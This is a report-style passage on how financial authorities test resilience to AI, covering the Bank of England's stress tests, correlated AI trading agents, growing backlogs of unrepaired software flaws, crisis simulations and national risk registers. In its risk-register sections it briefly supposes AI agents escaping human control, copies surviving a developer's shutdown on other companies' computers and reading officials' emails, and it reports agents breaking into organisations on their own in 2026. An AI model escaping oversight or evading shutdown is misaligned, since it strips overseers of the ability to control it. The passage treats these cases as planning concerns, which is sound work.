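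Claims Journal reported that AI valuations fall and AI development slows in the scenario. The hardware shortage could explain both. If chips and cooling equipment arrive late, data centres open late, and investors wait longer for the revenue they expected.

| | July 2026 AI scenario | Private-markets SWES |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Investors expect less from AI | A geopolitical crisis disrupts trade, energy and technology hardware |
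| Share prices | US market falls 45% over six quarters | FTSE All-Share index falls 35% |
| Credit spreads | Companies' spreads widen by 3.5 points | Spreads on European loans to heavily indebted companies widen by 3.9 points |
| British output | Falls by 2.2 points, as estimated by staff | Falls by 4%, as specified in the scenario |
| Who works out the response | Bank staff | 46 firms |

The two falls in output are not comparable, because only the 2.2 points is a finding. Staff calculated it from the assumed fall in share prices and the other shocks. The Bank gave SWES participants the 4 per cent fall at the start so that they could work out how it would affect their investments.

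The 46 participants, who joined voluntarily, include banks, insurers, pension funds and 17 managers of private equity and private credit funds. Those managers supplied information about their investments in more than 520 British companies. The median company owed about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and certain accounting charges. Five sectors, including information technology, made up over 85 per cent of the investments.

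An invented company, Marlow Payroll, illustrates the effect of that much debt. Marlow sells payroll software and earns £8 million a year before interest. It owes £48 million at 9 per cent, so it pays £4.3 million a year in interest. If interest rates generally rise by 3 points, it pays another £1.4 million. If it then has to renew the loan at a spread 3.9 points wider, it pays a further £1.9 million. Its annual interest bill is then £7.6 million, almost all of its £8 million in earnings, even before the recession reduces its sales.

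Its owners could put in more money, or its lender could extend the loan in the hope that conditions improve. Half of the private loans in the exercise fall due by 2030, when the scenario ends, so many participants will have to make that choice. As in the first SWES, a second round will let them revise their answers after seeing the combined results.

The exercise may also reveal disagreements about what assets are worth. Private loans and companies rarely change hands, so a fund might still value its stake in Marlow at last year's price while Marlow's lender already expects a loss. The Bank wants to know how participants would handle these differences under stress.

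The results alone will not show how much of the damage came from AI, because the scenario combines the AI shock with shocks to energy, trade and interest rates. To isolate AI's effect, the Bank would need to run the same recession without the AI shock and compare the two. It plans to vary some important assumptions, which could include the AI shock. The first round was nearly complete in October 2026, and the Bank expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027.

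### If AI succeeds

The fall in software companies' shares in early 2026 was a small example. Breeden wrote that worries about AI disruption had spread to private credit, because private lenders had lent heavily to software companies and those loans were hard to value.

Marlow Payroll could get into trouble this way without a recession. Suppose it has 5,000 customers who each pay £4,000 a year, for revenue of £20 million, and its costs are £12 million. Then a new AI model can do much of the same work cheaply. A quarter of Marlow's customers leave, and the rest demand a 20 per cent discount. Its revenue falls to £12 million (3,750 × £3,200), which covers its costs but leaves nothing for interest on its £48 million of debt.

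The effect on national output is harder to predict than when AI disappoints. Marlow's present and former customers keep much of the £8 million it has lost, and they can spend or invest it elsewhere. The economy as a whole may be better off, but Marlow's staff could lose their jobs and its lender could lose most of the loan. If many such companies failed together, lenders might also become cautious towards healthy ones.

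The Bank's July analysis of AI and markets left out effects through the labour market, which staff intend to study later. This is a large omission because, if AI displaced many office workers within a year or two, some could fall behind on their mortgages, and banks would take losses on loans with no obvious connection to technology.

The current SWES doesn't test this case either, since it assumes that AI development slows. In that scenario, Marlow would suffer from the recession but face less of a threat from AI. A lender could therefore do well in the exercise and still be badly exposed to losses if AI succeeds.

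A data centre and Marlow could both fail if AI became good enough to replace payroll software and so cheap that data centres couldn't earn enough to repay their debts. An investor that lent £50 million to each, expecting one to do well if the other did badly, could then lose money on both loans. In July the Bank of England told financial firms to keep track of how AI was changing which assets lose value together.

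### When trading agents act alike

If 100 trading agents decide independently, many of their orders cancel out because some buy while others sell. Far fewer orders cancel out if the agents tend to make the same decision.

Suppose each agent places one order a day and is as likely to buy as to sell. The standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average, is one unit for each agent's order. For n agents of equal size whose orders have a correlation of ρ (rho) with one another, the standard deviation of their total orders is

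√(n × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

If the 100 agents are independent, ρ is zero and the result is √100, or 10 units. If ρ is 0.5, the result is √(100 × 50.5), or about 71 units. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if half the variance in every agent's orders came from something they all share, such as the same model's interpretation of the news.

Whether this matters depends on how much other investors are willing to buy. Suppose they will buy up to 30 units a day at close to the current price, and the agents' total orders follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

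| Correlation between agents | Standard deviation of total orders | Chance that net sales exceed 30 units in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 14 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 33 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 71 | 34% |
| 1 | 100 | 38% |

Independent agents would overwhelm the buyers on about one day in three years of trading, but agents with a correlation of 0.5 would do so on about one day in three. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice by watching any two agents, would make such a day more than ten times as likely as it is with independent agents.

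Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 agents, the standard deviation is about 32 if they are independent and 707 if their correlation is 0.5. A supervisor who counted 1,000 separate traders could conclude that the market was diverse even if most of them relied on one or two models.

Correlated trading can also steady a market, for instance if AI agents all buy after prices have fallen too far. Researchers therefore need to know what makes agents act alike and in which direction they then trade. They can't yet learn this from real trading records, because firms mostly use agents for research and other lower-risk work.

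### Simulated markets

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes an artificial stock market in which language-model agents trade against one another, using different strategies set by written instructions. The market keeps a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, fills some orders only in part and pays dividends. The paper suggests that similar instructions could lead many agents to make similar trades, so firms that word their instructions alike could cause herding even if they use different models.

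The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (2026), a simulation for central banks' own use. It will compare language models acting as portfolio managers with simpler programs that follow fixed rules. Researchers will watch how the models interpret information, divide their money between investments and respond to limits. The project was still under way in June 2026.

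A market simulation might give every AI agent the same price history, the same news and a starting portfolio. Each agent decides what to buy or sell, the program matches the orders and calculates new prices, and the agents decide again. Researchers can then repeat the run with one change, such as the mix of models. If 100 agents that use one model all sell after bad news, but 25 agents on each of four models respond in different ways, the shared model is probably the cause. If both groups sell, the cause may be the instructions or similar training data.

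The BIS also plans to examine how agents amplify stress and whether authorities could influence their behaviour. Breeden suggested exploring how firms could take account of public policy when they set their agents' goals. This could be difficult. A fund that told its agent not to sell during a crisis might help the market but lose its clients' money, and it would have little reason to hold back if its competitors kept selling.

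These simulations leave out much that decides how a real crisis develops:

- A human manager may switch an agent off, or a firm's risk limits may force it to sell when it would rather wait.
- Lenders may demand their money back, so that a fund has to sell whatever its model recommends.
- Pension funds and other slow-moving investors may buy when prices become low enough, and exchanges may suspend trading.
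- Firms may give their agents private data and instructions that researchers never see.

Researchers can add some of these features, but they have to decide how each one works. If they assume that selling 10 units lowers the price by 1 per cent, a first round of 71 units sold lowers it by about 7 per cent. If they assume 3 per cent instead, the same first round of sales lowers it by about 21 per cent. Simulations are therefore better for comparing arrangements, such as one shared model against four, than for predicting the size of a crash.

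Language models' training data also covers a good deal of financial history. If researchers test an agent with news that resembles the events of 2008, it may do well because that data described what happened next. It would have no such help in a new kind of crisis. Using invented companies and events reduces this problem, but researchers can't be sure that a model hasn't matched them to past events.

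### Work by other authorities

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two scenarios in a February 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence: Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future*. In the first, people adopt generative AI gradually and mainly use it to improve what they already do, though productivity still rises widely. In the second, AI transforms the economy and greatly extends what people can do. Barr also warned that widespread use of AI in finance could lead to herding and make markets more volatile.

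AI succeeds to some degree in both of Barr's scenarios, so neither matches the Bank of England's July scenario, in which AI disappoints investors. His transformative scenario is closer to addressing what happens to firms and workers displaced by AI. Barr set out the scenarios for policymakers to consider, and banks did not have to estimate their losses or say how they would respond.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has concentrated on monitoring and good practice. Breeden's letter lists its AI reports of 2017, 2024 and 2025, the last of which covered how to monitor AI adoption and the weaknesses that come with it. In June 2026 the FSB began consulting on sound practices for financial firms that use AI. In April the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published an analysis of AI agents in payments, which notes that AI systems' results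 depend partly on chance, whereas payment systems must produce the same result every time.

None of this FSB and IMF work is a scenario exercise in which firms respond to a common shock. The ECB's 2026 reverse stress test did involve banks, but it covered geopolitical risk. A bank could have included the loss of AI chip supplies in its scenario, but the ECB did not require this.

The Bank based its estimate of 2.2 points on past data about how companies respond to more expensive credit, and had to assume that they would still respond the same way. In the private-markets SWES, by contrast, lenders say whether they would extend a loan or sell it. They may act differently in a real crisis, but the Bank can at least check whether their plans conflict.

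### A possible AI-focused SWES

In October 2026 the Bank was considering turmoil caused by AI as a subject for its next SWES, but it had other options and had made no decision, according to people familiar with the discussions cited by Claims Journal. The frontier AI scenario that the Bank confirmed in November is for a separate exercise, its 2027 operational stress test. Milliken and Seers reported that deputy governor Katharine Braddick said at the November press conference that keeping the financial system resilient if investors turned against AI was a top priority.

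If the Bank chooses AI, it will still have to decide which scenario to test. An exercise on a collapse in AI investment would need to include the banks, insurers and funds that hold AI companies' shares and debt, and it might cover several years because loans fall due gradually. An exercise on trading agents would need to include hedge funds, trading firms and perhaps the companies that supply their models, and it might cover only a few days. Participants would also have to find out which models their agents use and who can switch the agents off, which some may not yet know.

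## Exercises on cyberattack and operational failure

Authorities that study cyberattacks and technical failures mainly want to know which services would stop and how soon firms could restore them. A two-day payments failure that costs Harbour Bank £50 million would barely change its capital ratio, but thousands of people might have to wait for their wages.

In *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, Oakes described how the FPC's work has widened. After the 2008 crisis the committee concentrated on rebuilding banks' capital and testing it every year. It now also worries about anything that could interrupt "vital services", which include payments, lending and insurance. Capital still matters in a long outage, because customers who lose confidence may withdraw their deposits and force the bank to sell assets at a loss. In the first few days, though, the bank needs working systems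 and enough cash.

### Impact tolerance

An impact tolerance, the longest disruption that a firm or authority will accept, applies to the service that customers receive. A bank whose main payment system is down may still be within its tolerance if it can pay wages by another route.

Harbour Bank, for example, decides that no wage payment should be more than 48 hours late. On payday, attackers damage its payment system, and the bank works through four steps.

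| Step | Time needed | Total since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the attack and disconnect the damaged systems | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Rebuild the payment system from a clean copy | 26 hours | 30 hours |
| Check that the records are correct | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Persuade other banks to reconnect | 12 hours | 52 hours |

The bank misses its tolerance by four hours. Its engineers might have promised recovery in 30 hours, when the rebuilt system would work, but wages cannot reach other banks until those banks trust it enough to reconnect. If all the banks had agreed beforehand what evidence they would need, reconnection might take six hours, and the total would fall to 46.

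The disruption continues after the system restarts. Harbour Bank normally handles 1 million payments a day and can process at most 1.5 million. After a two-day outage, 2 million payments are waiting. The bank can clear only 500,000 of them a day while keeping up with new ones, so it needs four days to catch up. It also has to decide which payments to process first.

A tolerance that suits one bank may be too long for the whole system. If Harbour Bank alone is out of action for 40 hours, many of its customers can borrow from relatives or use an account elsewhere. If ten banks are out at once for that long, each is within its 48-hour limit, but far more households have no other way to pay. This is one reason for the FPC to have a tolerance for payments and settlement that is separate from those of individual firms.

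### From an AI capability to a repair backlog

"AI models find software flaws three times as fast" is an assumption about capability, and a bank can't do much with it in that form. Designers can convert it into a number that the bank's managers already track. In this invented case, a bank used to learn of 100 serious flaws a month and had enough staff to repair 200. AI then triples the flow to 300, while the bank still repairs 200:

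unrepaired flaws = months × (new flaws per month − repairs per month)

6 × (300 − 200) = 600

After six months, 600 flaws remain. If the bank repairs them in the order they arrive, at 200 a month, attackers have three months to find and use a new flaw before the bank repairs it.

If AI had only doubled the flow of flaws, the bank would have had no backlog. An authority that can't tell whether AI will double or triple the flow therefore can't say whether the bank will have one. But it can ask how many flaws a month the bank can handle, and the bank can work out that the answer is 200 without a forecast of AI progress.

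| What changes | Repairs | Unrepaired flaws after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 a month | 600 |
| The bank adds repair staff after three months | 200 a month, then 350 | 150 |
| The bank repairs the most important flaws first | 200 a month | 600, nearly all minor |
| The bank could repair 300 a month, but a supplier is slow | 240 a month | 360, all in the supplier's software |

Faster repair also means more of the hurried changes that cause outages, and Bailey warned in his July letter that these could become a systemic risk in themselves.

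Triage means sorting flaws by urgency. If only 60 of the 300 monthly flaws could stop an important service, the bank can repair all 60 and use its remaining capacity on the others. The total backlog stays at 600, but the danger is much lower. However, if the bank mistakes one in 20 urgent flaws for a minor one, it will misclassify 18 in six months, and about seven of those will still be open at the end.

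In the supplier case, 120 of the 300 flaws are in software that only the supplier can fix, and it produces 60 fixes a month. The bank repairs the other 180 itself, but hiring more people would not reduce the 360 unfixed flaws that build up in the supplier's software. All the supplier's other clients have the same 360 flaws, so an attacker who learns to exploit one could disrupt many banks at once.

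Suppliers also cause problems when there is no attack. According to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), the European Central Bank found that about one-fifth of cyber incidents at euro-zone banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers. Malicious actions caused a relatively small share of the major incidents. But the ECB noted that large providers often have privileged access to the most capable models and know how to use them, so a bank that left one might repair flaws more slowly.

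### What earlier cyber stress tests found

The Bank of England has run cyber stress tests for several years and now calls them Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Tests (CORSTs). According to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, for the 2022 test the Bank asked providers and users of a British retail payments scheme to estimate the effects of a data integrity problem, in which the system may still run but nobody can trust its records.

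Recovery time alone is a misleading measure here. If an attacker has changed the amounts of 1,000 payments out of a million, the bank can stop all million while it looks for the altered ones, or it can keep processing payments and pass the errors on to other banks. Rushing to resume payments within its impact tolerance may therefore do more harm than exceeding it.

The Bank concluded that firms should plan for mitigation as well as for contingencies. A contingency is another way to deliver the payment, while mitigation reduces the harm when the payment doesn't arrive, for instance by giving customers credit. Harbour Bank could lend £500 each to 100,000 workers whose wages are late, so that they can pay for food and rent. This would take £50 million for a few days. But the bank would need to know who was due to be paid, and it might not be able to find out from the corrupted records. The ECB's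 advice that banks' customers should hold "sufficient cash", which CNA also reported, is a form of mitigation that works without any bank's computers.

The 2022 test was exploratory and did not set any firm's capital, but it led the FPC to revise its impact tolerance for payments and settlement, which is the standard the authorities use to judge disruption.

The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which financial firms provide to each other. Participants supplied data and attended workshops to discuss how they would respond. The Bank wanted to know how a disruption could spread through financial, operational and confidence channels. A single failed trade can involve all three. For example, a fund might sell £200 million of bonds while the firm that settles the trade is offline, so the fund can't complete the sale (operational). It then lacks the £200 million it owes to a lender (financial).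 The lender can't tell whether the fund is delayed or insolvent, and it stops lending to similar funds too (confidence).

In findings published in July 2025, the Bank of England stressed that firms need to understand what disconnection involves. When an attack hits Harbour Bank, other banks may want to cut every link to it, which protects them but prolongs the outage for Harbour Bank's customers. They might instead block its emails and file transfers while still accepting payment instructions by a route they can check. The Bank of England wanted firms to keep such connections to the central market infrastructure where the risk allowed.

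The test also covered which payments should go first. A bank that puts a £300 million payment between two clearing houses ahead of 10,000 household bills might worry that it is breaking the rules on treating customers fairly. The FCA confirmed the role of those rules when firms prioritise transactions to protect financial stability. Firms can settle such questions more easily in a workshop than during an attack.

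### The 2026 and 2027 stress tests

In July 2025 the FPC approved three objectives for future tests. The tests should reveal weaknesses across the sector, examine how well firms can respond and recover alone and together, and help firms understand their part in systemic risk. The Bank of England describes CORST as an exploratory tool. The Bank invites systemically important firms to take part voluntarily, in rotation, and plans to look beyond payments and settlement. Institutions it doesn't regulate can join as observers and advisers, which could be useful if the scenario depends on how a technology company would behave.

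The 2026 test began in April and concerns disruption at a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing over the internet) and other outside suppliers. The Bank expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

The 2027 test will include the frontier AI scenario. Business Quarter reported that the test will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, including how individual institutions and the sector as a whole respond and restore services. In his July letter, Bailey expected the Bank's cyber exercises to put more weight on disruption at many firms at once and on failures that spread through shared technology. They would also need to test whether present arrangements would still work if AI left firms less time to contain an attack. In his view, faster and more complex attacks also mean that a scenario must be harsher to count as "severe but plausible".

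Harbour Bank's 52-hour recovery depended on a clean copy of its payment system. If the attackers had also damaged the copies and rebuilding from nothing had taken six days, the bank would have missed its tolerance by days instead of hours. Breeden raised this danger in October. "It's not enough now to assume that the cyber attackers won't get through," she said, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). She wanted "bare metal" recovery options for core services.

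Bailey said a bank could practise rebuilding a system from scratch in an isolated environment, or it could have a stand-in facility that delivers a minimum level of service. If wages and benefits make up 15 per cent of Harbour Bank's normal payments, and its stand-in can start within six hours and handle 20 per cent, the bank can stay within its tolerance for wages while the full rebuild takes a week. But a stand-in costs money every year, and it needs different software from the main system, or the same flaw could disable both.

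A 2027 test on the same timetable as its predecessor would produce findings in the summer of 2028, so participants may have to act on what they learn in the workshops without waiting for the report.

### Simulations in real time

In a simulation, firms have to react as the news comes in, whereas a stress test gives them months to gather data and think about their answers. Britain's financial authorities and industry have run a series of simulations called SIMEX. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* describes one held on 9 November 2018, which began with a broad, prolonged cyberattack. According to Data Protection Report (2019), 29 firms and market infrastructures took part, along with the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury.

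After the live day, the 2018 participants completed a "slow time" activity on a long outage at one of the world's most systemically important banks. Using both formats makes sense because they reveal different weaknesses. A live exercise can show that two firms have the wrong telephone number for each other, while a slower one gives participants time to work out which companies would run short of cash on the fifth day of an outage.

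SIMEX 22 lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022). The scenario in the next exercise, described in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024), was an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole sector needed to shut down and restart. No bank can settle the order of a restart alone. If banks can't reconnect until the payment system is running, and the system's operator wants to see that the banks are safe before starting it, somebody has to decide who goes first.

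In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) held an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider. CMORG brings together financial firms and authorities, and the Bank chairs it jointly with the trade body UK Finance. The simulation was probably SIMEX26, the exercise the Bank aligned its 2026 stress test with. Studying the same failure in a simulation and a stress test lets the Bank compare what firms did under pressure with what they later say they would do.

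The scenario resembled recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Milliken and Seers reported in November that the Bank had cited those outages as evidence that financial firms should not rely on a single provider of critical software. A cloud failure can happen without AI, but it could also cut off the AI tools a bank uses to repair flaws. If a bank repairs 350 flaws a month with those tools and 200 without them, its backlog would grow again while its staff were busy with the outage.

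Britain's financial authorities planned an exercise for December 2026 on how they would coordinate their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. Coordination is hard even when every authority does its own job well. For example, one authority might want to warn the public at noon so that people can make other arrangements, while another wants to wait until evening because an announcement could start a run on the affected bank. When several incidents happen at once, the same few officials may have to settle several of these disagreements in an afternoon.

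The American securities industry tested a similar overload in November 2025. Its trade association, SIFMA (2026), reported that the exercise combined a severe hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a market infrastructure and a state-backed cyberattack through a previously unknown flaw. The overlapping events strained participants' resources. AI-enabled attacks could do the same, and the response would be harder if the incidents shared a cause that nobody had yet identified.

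### Shared scenarios and tabletop exercises

CMORG has also published two AI attack scenarios for the industry, which produce results only when a firm applies them to its own systems. The firm can then work out, for example, how long its payments would stop, and compare its answers with those of other firms that used the same scenario. However, firms may all prepare for these two attacks and neglect others. Bailey wrote that CMORG also issued guidance on frontier AI in June 2026, with active support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

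A British exercise can't establish what happens when a bank's headquarters, its cloud provider and most of its customers are in three different countries. In October 2026, the G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the planned scenarios resembled the cyber catastrophes that insurers had modelled for years. The Bank of England and the US Treasury already chair a G7 group of cyber experts, and Bailey said in July that the group would speed up and expand its work on AI.

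The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises in 2024 with other public bodies and technology companies. Participants practised responding to security incidents involving AI systems, and the September exercise was set in the financial sector. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook, based on what it learned, on how companies and governments should share information about such incidents. The exercises are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before AI agents broke into real organisations on their own in 2026.

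| Exercise | Participants | Scenario | Output | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber stress test, 2022 | Providers and users of a retail payments scheme | Payment data that nobody can trust | Themes for the sector; revised FPC tolerance | Completed |
| Cyber stress test, 2024 | Providers and users of wholesale services | Hypothetical operational disruptions | Themes for the sector; a method for tracing effects on stability | Completed |
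| CORST, 2026 | Systemically important firms that volunteer | Failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers | Findings due in summer 2027 | Under way |
| CMORG simulation | Financial firms and authorities | Disruption at a global cloud provider | No results reported by late November | Held in October 2026 |
| Authorities' exercise | British financial authorities | Simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI | None yet | Set for December 2026 |
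| CORST, 2027 | Systemically important firms that volunteer | Disruption related to frontier AI | None yet | Planned |
| G7 tabletop exercises | G7 financial authorities | AI cyberattacks on banks | None yet | Approved in October 2026 |
| CISA tabletop exercises | Public bodies and technology companies | Security incidents involving AI systems | A playbook on sharing information | Held in 2024 |

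### Live security tests and questionnaires

In CBEST, a British testing programme, an accredited company attacks a financial firm's live systems to see how far it can get. The testers base the attack on current threats and work within legal and ethical limits. They examine the firm's defences, its knowledge of likely attackers and its ability to detect and respond to an intrusion, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*.

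This gives CBEST an advantage over scenario exercises, in which a bank can just say that it would notice an attack within four hours. ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* reported that the Bank's 2025 review of CBEST results found insufficient detection to be a common weakness. Business Quarter reported that the Bank is updating the programme to reflect what attackers can now do.

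Testers can't stop a real bank's payments for three days to see what happens, let alone do it to ten banks at once. In a scenario exercise, participants can assume that the attack has succeeded and study the consequences. They can also consider an attack that no tester can yet carry out.

Questionnaires are better than exercises for finding out what firms use and whom they depend on. In October 2026 the Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in financial services. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 196 respondents used AI. Among the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. An authority could use such answers to choose participants for an exercise, but could not learn from them what those firms would do if their agents suddenly stopped working.

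In September the FCA published its findings on how firms were using, testing and preparing for frontier AI models with cyber capabilities. Firms said that the value they got depended less on the model than on the "harness" of tools, controls and data around it, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*. Designers of an exercise should therefore not assume that two banks with the same model can repair the same number of flaws. One might go from repairing 200 flaws a month to 350, while the other only gets a longer list of flaws that its staff have no time to check.

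Evidence from live tests can also replace guesses in a scenario exercise. Harbour Bank allowed four hours to discover an attack and disconnect the damaged systems. If a live test showed that it needed 20 hours, its total recovery time would rise from 52 hours to 68, and it would miss its tolerance for wages by 20 hours instead of four.

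## National risk assessments and crisis exercises

A national government has to compare different kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, floods, pandemics and bombs, before it can decide how much to spend on preparing for each. The British government makes this comparison in an internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The latest published version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

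### How Britain compares unlike dangers

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which starts by describing a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the danger excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. In the river-flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses services such as electricity and telecoms for several weeks.

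Using the same standard for every risk keeps the comparison fair. If one department described an ordinary flood and another described the worst cyberattack it could imagine, the cyberattack would look more dangerous only because the second department was more pessimistic. In guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), each department is therefore asked for a "challenging yet plausible" case.

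The owner then scores the scenario for likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the bands:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Officials consider seven kinds of impact: on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. They base the score mainly on the most severe consequences, so a failure that injures nobody can still rank high if it cuts off essential services. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local areas then challenge the assessments.

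A future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national power cut is also rated catastrophic, but its likelihood is low. In 2026 the government raised the impact score of a water supply failure to 5 because further analysis indicated that the effects on essential services would be much worse than expected. Departments and local planners use the scenarios to write response plans and build the means to carry them out, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*.

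### Where the bands help and where they strain

Broad bands save experts from arguing over precise figures that nobody can justify. The upper limit of each middle band is five times its lower limit, so estimates of 6 per cent and 20 per cent both score 4.

But the experts may still disagree too widely for their estimates to fit in one band. In the earlier example of a two-day payments failure, the central estimate was one failure every 100 years, or a chance of about 2 per cent in two years, which would score 3. Estimates of the two-year chance ranged from about 0.2 per cent (the bottom of score 2) to about 15 per cent (the middle of score 4).

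A risk can also grow while staying in the same band. Suppose attackers have a 1.2 per cent chance of shutting down a water company within two years, and AI lets them make three times as many attempts. The chance rises to about 3.6 per cent, but the score stays at 3. If the chance had started at 2 per cent, the same increase in attempts would have raised it to about 5.9 per cent and the score to 4.

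Officials estimate the likelihood of a flood or an accident over five years and of an attack over two, because malicious threats can change faster. An attack with a 12 per cent chance in two years scores 4 for likelihood. If the risk stayed constant, its chance over five years would be about 27 per cent, which would score 5 on the scale for floods. A shorter period suits frontier AI, but someone who compares the two scores directly will underestimate how likely the attack is.

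The method is hardest to apply when no similar event has occurred. The guidance published by the Covid inquiry requires departments to base a scenario on suitable evidence, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Flood planners have river records, but planners for a large loss of control over AI agents would have no record of a national emergency to draw on, just tests of what the models can do and the small incidents of 2026.

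Officials could write a worst-case scenario for frontier AI even without a precedent, because the guidance doesn't require one. Britain's risk register already includes a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than Britain and its allies, although planners have no history of nuclear exchanges to estimate their frequency from. Scoring the likelihood would be harder. Officials might settle on a 3 after a long argument, and the chart would show it just like a 3 based on a century of rainfall records.

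The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the government's risk assessment method and recommended building scenarios to explore uncertainty. For AI, planners could write one scenario in which AI agents stop when their developer shuts down the model, and another in which copies survive on other companies' computers. Officials could then see that a plan is incomplete if it works only in the easier case, whatever likelihood score they chose.

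### AI as a chronic risk

The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), Britain's main national assessment of AI, is separate from this system of scores. Published in July 2025, it was the government's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term dangers. It covers 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology and cybersecurity, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. The Cabinet Office developed the approach with GO-Science, which also wrote the AI scenarios for 2030.

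A chronic risk erodes the economy, security or people's way of life over many years. Antibiotic resistance is an example, since a few more infections become hard to treat each year. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire. The National Risk Register remains the UK Government's main assessment of acute risks, and the government intends planners to use it alongside its assessment of chronic risks.

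The government still classed AI as a chronic risk in 2026. The July register has seven new risks, according to Defence Online's guide (2026), including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Another, "digital resilience failure", draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The guide discusses AI as a means of automating cyberattacks, but the changes it describes don't include an emergency in which AI agents escape human control.

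AI does enter the register indirectly, because risk owners must provide evidence at every update of how chronic risks, including AI, affect acute ones. For example, the owner of the new water risk would have to consider whether AI makes an attack on a treatment works more likely or more damaging.

This arrangement suits harms that build up slowly. An emergency team can't reverse a ten-year decline in entry-level jobs, and a single worst-case event would describe it poorly. The UK Government gives much the same reason for treating chronic risks separately, saying that they are widespread and continuous and so need a different method.

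A sudden AI emergency has a planning scenario only if it resembles an acute risk already in the register. If AI agents escaped from a company's test and spread through rented computers that several hospitals also use, the hospitals could follow their cyberattack plans and go back to paper records. But those plans might not specify who can order the company renting out the computers to shut down thousands of machines, whether hospitals may use the same AI model to repair the damage, or how officials should communicate if the agents can read their emails.

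The government's best answer to this objection is that many emergencies have the same consequences, so its stockpiles and expert response teams can help whatever the cause. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm, a spy or an AI agent cut the power. A separate AI plan would waste money if it only repeated the advice to have one.

A common plan for emergencies with different causes is less helpful when the right response depends on the cause. Engineers can reconnect a hospital after a storm as soon as they repair the power line, but if AI agents caused the power cut and are still in the control system, reconnecting the hospital may let them cause another.

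The government could keep AI as a chronic risk and still add a sudden AI emergency to the register. It already treats climate change as a chronic risk while giving its acute effects, such as floods and heatwaves, their own entries and response plans.

### The American assessment of global catastrophe

In December 2022 Congress required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The U.S. Code defines this as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The threats it names include pandemics, nuclear war and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies.

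The two agencies commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, examined AI alongside five other dangers. The quality of the evidence differed greatly:

| Danger | Estimate of likelihood | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | About one every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of near-Earth asteroids |
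| Supervolcano | About one every 15,000 years | Evidence of past eruptions, with gaps |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Below 1% | Climate observations and predictions, less certain for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | From negligible to above 80% | Well-understood direct effects, but human decisions can change the risk quickly |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | None | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

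(The sixth danger, a severe pandemic, also has no single figure in the summary of findings.)

Willis and colleagues described the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe as "deeply uncertain". It depends on many things, including human decisions about how safe to make the systems and how to use them. Their assessment covers harm that AI could do by worsening other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and harm from AI itself, including the disruption of critical infrastructure and people's loss of power over their own affairs. The uncertainty was too great to determine with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change over the next decade.

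The law left room for this refusal, since it calls for estimates for particular threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible" and requires an explanation of anything that limits the assessment. But it also calls for experts' estimates of the total risk over 30 years, without the same qualification. Leaving AI out of that total has the same effect as setting its risk at zero, so anyone who calculates the total has to put some number on AI.

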